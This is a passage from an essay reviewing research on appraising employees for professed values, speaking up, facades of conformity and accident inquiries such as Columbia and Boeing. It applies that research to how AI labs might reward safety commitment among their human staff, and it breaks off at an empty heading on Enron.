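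Khan's result is the strongest support in this literature for taking a mission seriously. The health workers received training about the mission, but no money or promotion for sounding committed afterwards. The financial incentive was for visiting homes, which an employer can check. The experiment therefore supports explaining a mission to staff much more than it supports grading them on it. An AI lab might also gain less from such training, since many of its staff already know the mission well enough to explain it.

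The health workers' mission also matched their employer's interests, because more visits benefited both children and the health service. But a lab's mission may require an employee to delay a product that the lab wants to sell.

Labs also worry that high salaries and fast promotion could fill a safety team with people who are drawn by pay and advancement. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, when the Zambian government was recruiting for a new community health job. In some districts, chosen at random, the advertisements stressed career prospects, and in the others they stressed service to the community. Everyone hired had the same job and the same prospects, so later differences between the two groups came from who had applied and been chosen rather than from what the job paid.

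The career advertisements attracted applicants who were on average less prosocial, meaning less motivated to help others, but only among the less able applicants. The more able applicants were just as prosocial as those who answered appeals to service, and they were the ones hired. They made 29% more household visits than workers recruited through those appeals, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

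Ambition and concern for other people can go together, and an employer that screens well need not choose between them. This should ease labs' concerns about offering good pay, and it is a reason not to treat an applicant's interest in a career as a sign of weak commitment. The Zambian recruiters, however, were choosing people to deliver care, and the evidence of their success is in visits and children's weight. A lab that hired equally able and ambitious people would probably get excellent engineers, but the Zambian result doesn't show whether they would risk a promotion to report that a model was unsafe, especially since people with promising careers have more to lose by reporting.

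### The experiment nobody has run

Festinger and Carlsmith are the only researchers here who paid people for stating a view, and each person was paid once, for a remark to a stranger. The other researchers paid people for work, varied what people heard about a mission, or varied how much choice people had in writing an essay. None of the researchers, including Festinger and Carlsmith, gave employees repeated rewards for displaying a belief to a manager who controlled their pay, and none counted how often people passed on bad news.

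Some of these findings carry over to AI labs better than others. If paying directly for performance does little for the quality of work, paying for statements about values probably does even less. Khan's finding that mission training improves unpaid tasks gives a lab reason to talk about its mission, whatever it decides about appraisals. The Zambian result applies reasonably well to hiring, at least at a lab that has many applicants and can test their ability. I put much less weight on crowding out as a prediction about belief, because a person who stops enjoying an activity has not necessarily changed her mind about a risk.

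A lab could fill much of the gap itself with an experiment. It could divide its teams at random into three groups and, for six months, rate one group partly on stated commitment, give another credit for reporting well-documented faults, and leave the third group's ratings unchanged. Auditors would slip known errors into test results, including some that would delay a launch if reported, and count how many each group reported during the six months and afterward. If teammates didn't influence one another, the lab would need roughly 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about what the tuition essays produced. Because they do, it would need more, and several labs might have to run the experiment together.

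## Surveys and company records on appraisal by values

Nobody has run that experiment, but many companies already rate their staff on values. Some evidence comes from what companies publish about these schemes and from surveys of employees. These sources cover far more people than an ethnographer or experimenter can usually reach. But companies choose what to publish, and surveys mostly record what people are willing to say about themselves.

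### How companies rate values

A values-based appraisal usually gives an employee two ratings. One is for what she achieved against her objectives, such as finishing a set of tests. The other is for how she went about it, judged against the company's values. Because values such as "integrity" can be interpreted in many ways, the company describes the behaviour it expects, often with examples of good and poor conduct. Her manager proposes both ratings, then meets other managers to check that they are applying the same standards, a step called calibration. The final ratings influence her raise, bonus and chances of promotion.

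Calibration can correct for a manager who rates everybody generously, but it is worse at correcting preferences that all the managers share. Supervisors tend to give higher ratings to people who resemble them. If everyone in a calibration meeting joined the lab for its mission and talks about it in the same way, they may not notice that they are favouring staff who talk like them.

Staff also need to understand the scheme. The Financial Services Culture Board, which assessed the culture of British financial firms, described some sensible practices, such as training line managers to assess behaviour. But employees in many firms told it they were confused about how their assessment, salary and bonus were linked. People who don't know what earns a bonus may just agree with the boss, as the workers in Prendergast's model do.

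Someone who reports a problem can be affected greatly by what the second rating measures. Suppose the engineer with the odd test runs writes them on the release form, and the launch slips by three weeks. Her lab pays a bonus of 2% of salary for each point on two five-point scales. If she had kept quiet, she would have scored 4 for "what" and 3 for "how". The missed launch date lowers her "what" rating to 2.

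| | "What" rating | "How" rating | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs and says nothing | 4 | 3 | 14% |
| She reports the runs, and the lab rates whether she "believes in safety" | 2 | 3 | 10% |
| She reports the runs, and the lab credits well-documented faults | 2 | 5 | 14% |

To rate her on "believes in safety", her manager has to infer what she believes. He could take her report as proof, but he may also remember that she was tense in meetings that month, while a colleague gave a moving talk about the mission, and leave her rating at 3. If the lab instead rewards staff for documenting faults, he has a dated report and a set of logs, which the other managers can also read. She still gains nothing overall, because the higher "how" rating only cancels the penalty in her "what" rating. To make reporting worthwhile, the lab would also have to stop counting justified delays against her objectives.

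The wording of the second criterion needs care as well. If the lab gave credit for "reported a fault that delayed a launch", someone who caught the same fault three months earlier, when fixing it delayed nothing, would get no credit. Staff could even gain by holding back a finding until the last week before launch. The lab would do better to credit the seriousness of the fault and the quality of the evidence. Some engineers work on sound systems with little to find, so a lab that marked people down for reporting nothing would soon receive many trivial reports.

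### Barclays after the Libor scandal

The British bank Barclays is a documented case of large-scale appraisal by values. In July 2012, after the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, had damaged the bank's reputation, its board commissioned the lawyer Anthony Salz to review its business practices. According to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Independent Review Released About Barclays' Business Practices*, the review, published in April 2013, found that the bank had lacked a common set of values and strong enough controls, and that its performance system had reflected financial results at the expense of other behaviour.

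City AM's *Barclays pay will be based on good behaviour* reported that the new chief executive, Antony Jenkins, wrote to staff while the Salz review was still under way. He told them that adherence to the bank's values would count as much as financial targets in performance assessments. The five values were respect, integrity, service, excellence and stewardship. The High Pay Centre's *Barclays deserves some credit for coming clean on pay bands* adds that the bank tied some top managers' incentive plans to a "balanced scorecard", which included longer-term and non-financial measures. The bank would pay out only for results achieved in line with the values.

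Barclays reported in 2016 that every employee's annual review included an assessment against the five values. By 2022, it was rating "what" and "how" separately and did not require an overall rating. It said this reinforced the equal importance of the two. In 2024, according to its *Fair Pay Report 2024*, the bank began assessing leaders against leadership behaviours.

One advantage of keeping the two ratings apart is that a very profitable year can't raise a trader's poor rating for conduct. But an employee still gets only one bonus, so somebody has to weigh the ratings against each other when setting it, and one could affect pay much more than the other even if they are officially equal.

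None of Barclays' five values explicitly covers reporting bad news. Integrity arguably includes it, but a manager could also read "respect" or "service" as a reason to keep objections private. A lab that borrowed the Barclays model would need to include candour in its descriptions of good behaviour, or staff could reasonably conclude that it wasn't part of the job.

Barclays has published one figure that bears on safety culture, the share of staff who agreed that it was safe to speak up. It rose from 79% in 2021 to 83% in 2022. There is little reason to credit the appraisal scheme with this encouraging rise, which came about nine years after Jenkins's letter, when the bank had changed much else. In 2016, for example, it made a non-executive director its "whistleblowers' champion", responsible for overseeing the protection of people who raised concerns.

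Regulators were also pressing the whole industry to change. In its *letter to remco chairs on the application of ex post risk adjustment* (2016), the Financial Conduct Authority told the heads of firms' remuneration committees that it would examine how they balanced risk against performance in bonuses and individual assessments. Rules on bankers' pay also capped bonuses for staff whose decisions could seriously affect a bank's risk. At Barclays, the cap was twice their fixed pay. A bank with no values scheme might have improved over the same years. Isolating the scheme's effect would require a comparison with similar banks that didn't adopt one, or with parts of Barclays that adopted it later.

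The speak-up figure also has a more basic limitation: it measures how safe people feel. The 17% who didn't agree may include many of those with something to report. A more informative test would compare the next "how" ratings of everyone who raised a concern in a given year with those of teammates who hadn't. AI labs that rate staff on values could make this comparison from their own records, if they can do so without exposing people who reported in confidence.

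Mohiya (2026), in *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, studied a large Saudi multinational through 197 messages that staff had posted on an internal platform and 39 private interviews. The company formally prohibited degrading treatment, but employees described supervisors who used appraisal ratings as leverage to make them comply. Employees had seen colleagues suffer retaliation and made a reasoned decision to stay silent. They also took the gap between the company's declared commitment to respect and its practice as evidence of whom the company would protect.

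Mohiya studied one hierarchical company, and the complaints were about mistreatment rather than technical dangers. But in any country, an employee has a reason not to complain about the person who rates her values. Mohiya recommends separating evaluation from investigation and letting employees appeal their ratings, and a lab could do both fairly cheaply.

### Ethics programmes and the reasons people follow rules

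Surveys of company ethics programmes give Jenkins's approach some support. Linda Treviño and colleagues surveyed employees at six large American companies in a 1999 study and concluded that an approach based on values worked best. They considered rewards for ethical conduct critical to that approach, along with fair treatment and consistency between policies and actions. The programmes did most harm where employees believed they existed only to protect top management from blame, or where the culture demanded unquestioning obedience.

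Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, studied one large financial services company. Employees' perception that its ethics programme was meant to affirm values was associated with seven outcomes in their attitudes and behaviour, and the perception that it was meant to enforce compliance was associated with four. These counts don't measure how large the differences were, and people who already like their employer will probably view its ethics programme more favourably.

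These studies are evidence for rewarding staff for ethical conduct rather than for professing ethical values. They also suggest that the same appraisal form could help at one lab and do harm at another, depending on what staff think it is for. If a lab introduced a rating for safety commitment just after an embarrassing accident, many staff would probably suspect it was meant to protect the leadership.

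In 1986, Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman studied 82 university employees and 162 students to test whether Kelman's distinctions matter at work. They measured whether each person's attachment to the institution rested on compliance, identification or internalization. People attached through identification or internalization did more to help the institution and were less likely to leave. Internalization also predicted who gave money to a fund-raising campaign.

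The donations are the most useful result, because donors give up money and get little in return. They suggest that attachment through shared values leads to a kind of effort that rewards don't easily produce. But the samples were small, and donating to a university doesn't put anyone's career at risk, so a generous donor might still avoid telling the dean that a laboratory was dangerous.

Tom Tyler and Steven Blader studied whether employees follow workplace rules because they expect to be caught breaking them or because they think the rules are right. In an article for NYU's Stern business school, where Blader taught, they describe a confidential survey of 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank. The survey asked how much attention supervisors paid to rule-following, how much a penalty would hurt, whether employees shared the company's values and whether they thought its authorities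 were entitled to obedience. Employees also reported how often they followed rules, broke them, and followed them when nobody would know.

In the bank, shared values and legitimacy predicted rule-following better than monitoring and penalties did. The second study was much larger, with 4,430 employees and 831 supervisors according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Values and legitimacy again predicted all three kinds of behaviour, and they had more influence than monitoring and penalties did on rule-following that nobody would see. But monitoring and penalties had more influence on ordinary compliance, which Tyler and Blader had not predicted. This fits reasonably well with Hu and colleagues' findings on workers who expected punishment.

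Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites an estimate from earlier work with Blader that incentives at work account for about 10% of the variance in employees' behaviour, and concludes that the impact of incentives may be limited. But 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, which is not negligible. A lab that stopped checking whether staff ran the required tests because it trusted their values would be giving up an effective control.

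The question about following rules when nobody would know comes close to the first test of internalization, but it relies on people's own accounts, and an employee who is keeping up a facade has good reason to answer "very often". Tyler and Blader collected supervisors' ratings to deal with exaggeration. These ratings help with conduct that supervisors can see, but they can't show whether employees follow rules when nobody is watching, which matters most to an AI lab.

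Rule-following is also an imperfect sign of good safety culture. Tyler and Blader measured legitimacy partly with the statement "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Someone who strongly agrees with it will probably follow testing rules faithfully, but may be slow to refuse when a supervisor asks them to sign off on a doubtful release. In the second study, legitimacy seemed to have a somewhat stronger effect than shared values. Deference to supervisors could therefore make a lab better at routine precautions but worse at hearing objections.

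Tyler argued that people come to see an organisation's rules as legitimate mainly because its procedures are fair. If so, a lab might do more for its staff's sense of responsibility by running appraisals fairly than by adding a rating for values. An arbitrary rating for integrity could even weaken the values it is meant to encourage.

### What companies advertise and what their staff see

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales compared what companies say about their values with what employees say about their managers.

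Guiso and colleagues first read the websites of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index. About 85% had a section on corporate culture. Innovation was the most common value, listed by 80% of companies, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. Advertising these values had no detectable relationship with profitability, stock market valuation or how often people brought class actions against the company. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. The researchers suspected that many of the statements were empty, since any company can easily put "integrity" on its website.

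They then used surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The surveys covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated whether management's actions matched its words and whether management was honest and ethical. These ratings did correlate with better performance. Companies with perceived integrity one standard deviation higher had a market value relative to assets that was 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability that was 0.09 higher. The unionized share of their workforce was 0.24 standard deviations lower, which Guiso and colleagues took as a sign of better industrial relations.

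These effects are small and don't prove that integrity causes success. A profitable company can more easily afford to keep its promises, and its employees may think well of managers who have just paid them a bonus. Guiso and colleagues worried especially about the "halo effect", in which people who are happy at work give favourable answers to everything. To reduce it, they adjusted for answers to questions that should have little to do with integrity, and the relationships remained.

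One of those questions was whether the company was a physically safe place to work. The adjustment makes sense for a study of profits, but in a study of safety it would remove some of what the study was trying to explain. The outcomes also didn't include accident rates or whether staff reported faults. The research therefore supports only a narrower lesson for AI labs, that what employees see their managers do is probably a better guide to a company than its stated values. An outsider would learn more about a lab from an anonymous survey on whether its leaders keep their word than from its charter.

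Publicly traded companies also scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues thought the stock market might undervalue integrity in the short term, leading managers who care about the share price to invest too little in it. Companies that had taken venture capital didn't seem to lose integrity when they went public, but those with a large shareholder had lower scores. All the companies had applied to be on a list of good employers, so the sample probably leaves out companies with the worst relations between managers and staff.

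### Facades of conformity

An employee who doesn't share the company's values can leave, argue or pretend to share them. In *And the award for best actor goes to* (2003), the management researcher Patricia Hewlin introduced the idea of facades of conformity to describe this pretence, and proposed that reward systems are one of its causes. Her theory is close to the worry about values-based appraisal, but she had not yet tested it.

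Hewlin tested part of the theory in *Wearing the cloak* (2009), a survey of 238 employees in several industries. How much people pretended was related to whether they felt excluded from decisions, whether they belonged to a minority, how closely they monitored the impression they made, and how far they put the group before the individual. Reward systems were not among these factors, so the survey doesn't show that rewarding values makes people fake them. It does suggest that a lab could reduce pretence by giving staff more say in decisions, and it gives a reason to check whether people from minority groups are under more pressure than others to seem committed.

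Hewlin's scale measures facades by asking people to rate six statements, such as "I withhold personal values that conflict with organisational values", from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Tumelo and Donald (2025), in *Perceived job insecurity, facades of conformity, emotional exhaustion and disengagement*, used the scale with 139 employees in southern Africa, mostly in Botswana. The average score was 15 out of 30, so some pretence seems to be normal. People who feared for their jobs pretended more (a correlation of 0.43). Those who pretended more were also more exhausted (0.43) and more detached from their work (0.57).

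These are fairly strong correlations for a workplace survey. But Tumelo and Donald measured everything at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Someone who is already exhausted may become disillusioned with the company and start hiding that disillusionment. Employers refused to let their staff be surveyed, so the researchers recruited through social media. More than half the participants had worked for two years or less, and few of them can have had the job security of a senior AI researcher.

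In Hewlin's survey, people who pretended more were more exhausted, and exhaustion went with an intention to leave. In *The effects of facades of conformity on employee voice and job satisfaction* (2019), Chou, Fang and Yeh proposed that exhaustion also makes people speak up less, and examined this with 401 pairs of employers and employees at a large manufacturer. If they are right, a lab that pushes doubters into pretending would lose some of their warnings because they were exhausted, even on subjects where they had nothing to hide.

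Other researchers doubt that pretending has to be so tiring. Stormer and Devine, as described by Tumelo and Donald, argue that people feel little inner conflict when a reward seems to justify acting against their values. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned similarly about the students they paid $20. Tumelo and Donald thought their own results counted against this, since people who feared losing their jobs had a good reason to pretend and still seemed to suffer for it. But the scale measures only how much people pretend, not whether it bothers them. A well-paid sceptic at an AI lab might be quite comfortable pretending, and then neither burnout nor resignations would reveal the pretence.

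Lab staff may pretend more to share their lab's values when they think its leaders have high integrity. Burnett, Dumas and Hewlin (2015), in *To thine own self be true?*, led students to believe that their values differed from those of their discussion group and their university's administration. The students pretended more when they thought the group's leader had high integrity. A two-wave survey of employed adults found the same pattern, and people who pretended more were also less engaged in their work.

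At AI labs, this finding means that leaders who sincerely care about safety may hear less dissent than cynical leaders would. It doesn't contradict Guiso and colleagues, since principled leaders could get better work from the majority who share their values while making the rest more guarded. The guarded minority might include both people who think AI risk is exaggerated and people who think the lab itself is reckless, and silence from the second group is more dangerous.

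*Limiting facades of conformity and its impact* reports a survey of 155 doctoral students and a study that followed 286 working adults over time. In both, people pretended less when they felt that the organisation supported them and when they had a good relationship with their supervisor. This support doesn't depend on rating anyone's values, and a manager who has to rate staff on their values may find it harder to give.

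### People who leave before the survey

If exhaustion from pretending makes people want to leave, surveys will miss many of the people a values scheme has affected most. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees think it is careless about safety. Over the next year, half of them leave, but only a tenth of the others do. Of the 82 who remain, 10 think the lab is careless. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would show that the share of critics had fallen from 20% to 12%, although nobody had changed their mind and the lab was no safer.

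Hiring can exaggerate the effect. If the lab fills the 18 vacancies with applicants who express enthusiasm for its mission, the proportion falls to 10%, and its leaders may credit the appraisal scheme. A survey of current staff would give them no reason to doubt it. To check, they would have to follow the same people from year to year and ask those who left what they had thought of the lab's safety while they worked there. Former employees no longer have a rating to protect, but their answers also need some caution because they may be bitter or bound by confidentiality agreements.

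## How safety dissent fares: studies of speaking up and accident inquiries

Some employees who think their lab is careless leave without saying so, but others raise their concerns first. Psychologists have made opposite predictions about whether a group's most committed members will speak up. One is that they object more than other members because they care what happens to the group. The other is that they keep quiet, excuse harm done for the cause and turn on colleagues who criticise it. A lab that hires and promotes committed people should hear more bad news if the first prediction is right, but less if the second is, even if nobody is faking commitment.

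### Loyal dissenters

The psychologist Dominic Packer made the case for the first prediction in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). His normative conflict model starts from the finding that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, meaning what members generally do and approve of. Packer argued that when these people come to believe a norm is harming the group, they challenge it in order to change it, while members who care less about the group tend to distance themselves from it.

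Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model in four studies. In the experiments, they asked some students to think about how a norm could harm their group, and others to think about how it could harm individuals. Students who identified strongly with their group were willing to dissent only after thinking about harm to the group.

Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, combined part of these data with a similar experiment, for a sample of 145 University of Toronto students. The researchers told them that 84% of their fellow students were fairly relaxed about plagiarism or, in the other version, wanted limits on free speech on campus. The students wrote arguments about the harm this could do to the group or to individuals, then rated how willing they would be to oppose it publicly, for example in a speech or a letter to the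 student newspaper. Those who wrote about harm to the group were 0.31 points more willing to dissent, on a six-point scale, for each extra point of identification, also on a six-point scale. Among those who wrote about harm to individuals, identification made no reliable difference.

Saying that one would give a speech is easier than giving it, so Packer and Chasteen also measured what students wrote in an online chat room, where the other participants were fictitious. The results were similar. Nobody there could affect a student's pay, and Packer acknowledged that people may find it easier to disagree in a fairly anonymous chat room than in riskier settings.

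The experiments also compared only harm to the university and harm to individual students. They did not test harm to outsiders, who would be most of the people hurt by a dangerous AI model. An engineer who identifies with her lab might object to inadequate testing because an accident would ruin the lab, but it is less clear whether she would object as readily on behalf of strangers.

Dahling and Gutworth (2017), in *Loyal rebels*, tested the model in ordinary workplaces. They asked 539 full-time American employees how strongly they identified with their employer, whether its rules held it back, and how often they felt uneasy about the way it did things. A month later, the same people reported how much they broke rules for the good of the company, its customers or their colleagues. Stronger identification was associated with more of this well-meant rule-breaking only among people who often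 felt uneasy, and the effect was small.

The study's more relevant finding for a lab is that employees who identified strongly with their employer were much less likely to think its rules were at fault (a correlation of −0.57). These employees were the most inclined to act on a problem but were less likely to see one, and overall they broke rules slightly less than their colleagues did. The correlation doesn't show that loyalty keeps people from noticing bad rules, since staff may feel more loyal to companies with sensible ones.

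Well-meant rule-breaking is also a doubtful proxy for safety dissent. One statement in the questionnaire was about violating policies to save the company time and money, and an engineer who skipped a slow safety test to protect a launch date could truthfully agree with it. Dahling and Gutworth dropped two statements from their measure of faulty rules, one about dangerous rules and one about rules that encourage unethical behaviour, because they fitted least well with the rest. Their evidence is therefore mainly about rules that people find wasteful or counterproductive.

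They also describe later work by Packer and colleagues, which found that strongly identified people were more likely to dissent when they thought about their goals in abstract, long-term terms. When they thought about immediate, concrete goals, they put the group's stability first. Goals are immediate and concrete in the week of a launch, so a lab would probably hear more objections from its loyal staff if it asked for them months earlier.

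Packer's 2010 paper, which was mainly about personality, suggests something else a lab could look for in applicants. Conscientious students were more willing to dissent, but only if they were also open to unfamiliar ideas. This held whether they had thought about harm to the group or to individuals, and whether or not they identified with the group. The three samples were small, the largest being the 145 students, and Packer had collected all the data for other purposes. Still, an applicant with both traits may be more willing to dissent than one who is merely enthusiastic about the lab.

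### Harm done for the organisation

The first evidence for the second prediction comes from *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010), which studied "unethical pro-organizational behaviour", meaning wrongdoing on an employer's behalf, such as hiding damaging information from the public to protect the company. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to behave this way if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Because the effect depended on that belief, the study doesn't show that loyal employees in general are dishonest.

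Umphress and Bingham (2011) suggested that people manage this by overlooking the moral side of their actions. An engineer who leaves three odd test runs out of a summary may think of it as keeping the document short or protecting the lab from a misleading headline.

The role of favours is worrying for a lab that rewards commitment. Someone promoted for devotion to the mission has received a large favour, and may feel that loyalty is the decent way to repay it. The reward could then make her less candid even though she is still sincere. This is only a guess, because Umphress and colleagues didn't study rewards for commitment.

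Packer and Umphress make different predictions, but in both accounts loyal people do what they think will help the group. An engineer who thinks a release endangers her lab will object to it, but she may help hide the reason for a delay if she thinks delaying is the greater danger. Which prediction holds depends on whether committed members see the practice itself or criticism of it as the threat. A lab's leaders have a lot of influence over that, especially through how they talk about staying ahead of rivals.

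It also depends on what people are committed to. The zookeepers were committed to their occupation more than their employer. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the drawbacks of identifying with an organisation, describes the opposite extreme, in which people who rely on membership for almost all their needs may suppress their disagreements and support unethical acts.

### Colleagues who have already gone along

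Colleagues who went along may also dislike someone who objects. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) studied how people react to someone who refuses, on principle, to do what they have just done themselves. In the first study, participants who had given a speech contradicting their own views disliked a person who had refused to give one, while uninvolved people preferred that person to someone who had obeyed.

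Other studies in the paper used a staged burglary investigation. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the fourth study. Students saw photographs and descriptions of three suspects and had to pick the likeliest burglar. The experimenters had arranged the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect, who had a criminal record and no alibi. The students then read a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. Depending on the form, this person had either chosen the Black suspect or refused to choose, calling it offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect.

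Minson and Monin summarise the burglary results in *Do-gooder derogation* (2011). Observers who hadn't done the task preferred the refuser, but people who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser, apparently because they expected the refuser to dislike them. The dislike was weaker among people who had first written about a time they lived up to one of their own values. The Reproducibility Project, which repeated a hundred psychology studies, reran this last experiment online with 75 people. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the rerun could reliably detect only a large effect.

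Suppose the engineer with the odd test runs refuses to sign the release form. Her teammates signed a similar form for the last model, after similar testing. They can easily take her refusal as criticism of that decision, even though she hasn't mentioned it. People who think of themselves as careful about safety might mind this more than people who don't, though Monin and colleagues didn't compare the two groups. A lab could reduce the problem by sending refusals to reviewers who had no part in earlier releases.

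Colleagues don't always react badly. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) cite research on punishment suggesting that moral objections can reaffirm a group's shared values, so people who witness an objection respond well. This could happen at a lab where most staff already doubt a release, but it seems less likely where they have just spent a month preparing it.

### How managers rate people who speak up

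An objector's pay depends more on her manager. Burris (2012) distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies, the first of which collected ratings from 281 restaurants. People who more often challenged existing practices had lower performance ratings, and people who supported those practices had higher ones.

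Restaurant staff who complain a lot may also be worse at their jobs, so Burris ran two experiments. In the first, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing policy. They rated the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the second, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply strategy for a small bookshop chain. Again, members who challenged more got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

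The drop in perceived loyalty is the finding most relevant to rewarding commitment. A manager rating an employee's performance can at least see that the work is good, but one rating her commitment is judging something very close to loyalty, which Burris's participants rated lower when people objected. In the earlier calculation, an objection lowered a person's chance of promotion if the manager expected committed people to object less than others, and Burris's participants reacted as though they expected this.

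Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up, and most of the relevant studies found that those who spoke up got better performance ratings. Many of these studies took all their measurements at one time, so the link may arise because good employees speak up more when managers already respect them. Even so, the review rules out any simple claim that managers punish people for speaking up.

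How people fare when they speak up depends heavily on what they say. Researchers separate promotive voice, which suggests improvements, from prohibitive voice, which warns about harmful practices. A safety objection is nearly always a warning. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, managers are more likely to back suggestions than warnings. In one set of studies, colleagues supported people who made ethical suggestions but not people who gave ethical warnings. Giving warnings also tended to leave people drained, and they then spoke up less. Staff at a lab could therefore propose many improvements to the test suite while saying very little about which tests the model failed.

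Managers also felt more threatened when employees raised an issue in public, and liked employees less for going over their heads. They were more receptive when employees phrased the point as a question. After a manager turned an idea down, employees kept speaking up only if the manager explained the refusal sensitively.

A good relationship with a manager may do little to help employees raise concerns or get them heard. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* reports a study in which employees with strong ties to their managers did not raise more concerns, and their managers were not more receptive to them, although the researchers had expected both to increase. Well-liked leaders of a close-knit lab shouldn't assume that they hear more bad news than leaders of a colder one.

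Many employees never speak up at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation and found them reluctant to offer even suggestions that would plainly help the company. They then used surveys to test how common these beliefs were and whether they helped explain silence. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's notes on the paper, lists the five beliefs they measured. The right-hand column below applies each to the engineer.

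| Unspoken rule | How it could keep the engineer quiet |
|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism of the work personally | Her manager designed the test plan |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | She has a few odd runs and no explanation for them |
| Don't go over the boss's head | Only someone two levels up can delay the launch |
| Don't embarrass the boss in front of others | The decision-makers all meet only at the release review |
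| Speaking up damages your career | Appraisals are next month |

*Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a later paper, mentions the proposal that people learn these rules in early socialisation, before they join an organisation. If so, an engineer may withhold a warning that her manager would have welcomed, and the manager won't know it existed. Saying "my door is open" doesn't remove a rule that people follow without thinking. Leaders would have to ask particular people specific questions, such as which result from this week's testing they least understand.

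### Columbia and the missing photographs

Experiments on speaking up last an hour or so, and the dangers in them are minor or imaginary. Accident inquiries deal with real danger, and investigators can often obtain emails and minutes that no ethnographer would see. But nobody holds an inquiry when a warning works, or when managers ignore a warning and nothing happens, so inquiries can't show how often dissent succeeds. They also can't isolate the effect of rewarding commitment, because each covers a single organisation in which many things went wrong at once. They are most useful for showing the steps by which a warning gets lost.

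About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report described three requests for pictures that might have shown the damage. Engineers and managers made these requests while the shuttle was in orbit, but NASA obtained no pictures.

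Engineers who reviewed film of the launch noticed the strike the next day, and the head of their group asked a shuttle manager about getting images from the military. A few days later, a team of NASA and contractor engineers assessing the damage also wanted pictures. A contractor's manager telephoned a request to a manager in the shuttle programme. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment team, emailed another to his own superiors in engineering.

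By 22 January, NASA managers had begun to approach the Defense Department informally. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had an official requirement for the images. She did not ask the engineers on the assessment team, found nobody, and ended the effort. Managers assumed from the lack of a formal request that nobody needed the images, while the engineers took the refusal as a sign that managers had considered their case and rejected it.

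To get the images, the engineers also had to show that the need was mandatory, but they couldn't show this because, without the images, they couldn't tell how bad the damage was. The board observed that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The agency's procedures thus enforced the second rule in the table.

Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. In it, he cited the posters around NASA that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

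Rocha had fully internalised the value on the poster, and he had already raised the matter once with his superiors. The third rule in the table stopped him. The engineers were already committed to safety, so more commitment would probably have changed little. A standing right for the assessment team to order photographs, without proving that the shuttle was in danger, might have made a large difference. The equivalent at an AI lab would be to let any member of an evaluation team order another week of tests.

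NASA's managers also cared about safety, but they had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem after foam hit earlier shuttles without disaster. They were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. At the board's request, NASA studied whether a second shuttle could have rescued the crew if managers had known of the damage early enough. It found that a rescue would have been very difficult but feasible.

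Columbia shows that people can stay silent at the critical moment despite sincere commitment and a prominent slogan. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding professed commitment to safety, because NASA, as far as the board reported, did not pay people for it.

### Boeing's staff and their safety culture

The report on Boeing comes closer to addressing pay. Two crashes of the company's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress later ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies that do some certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The panel published its findings on Boeing in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing more than 250 people.

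The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. The company had introduced a formal safety management system and described it at length, but many employees couldn't say how it worked or what it required of them. Frequent changes to procedures also confused people. Some interviewees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

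Some Boeing employees check designs on the regulator's behalf, and they sometimes have to tell the company that pays them that an aircraft doesn't meet the rules. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel thought this was an improvement but found that it still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

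A safety evaluator at an AI lab is in a similar position, and a vague appraisal criterion makes it easier to retaliate against her. Her manager would struggle to justify marking down her technical work a month after praising it, but could fairly easily write that she has seemed less aligned with the mission lately.

The panel didn't measure how often retaliation happened. People who fear it may be mistaken, but their fear keeps them just as quiet. The panel's evidence also came from a company already in trouble, where staff had good reason to be suspicious. Still, it shows that employees can be confused and frightened under a safety programme that looks complete on paper, so outsiders should be cautious about judging an AI lab's safety culture by its published framework.

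### Enron's rankings

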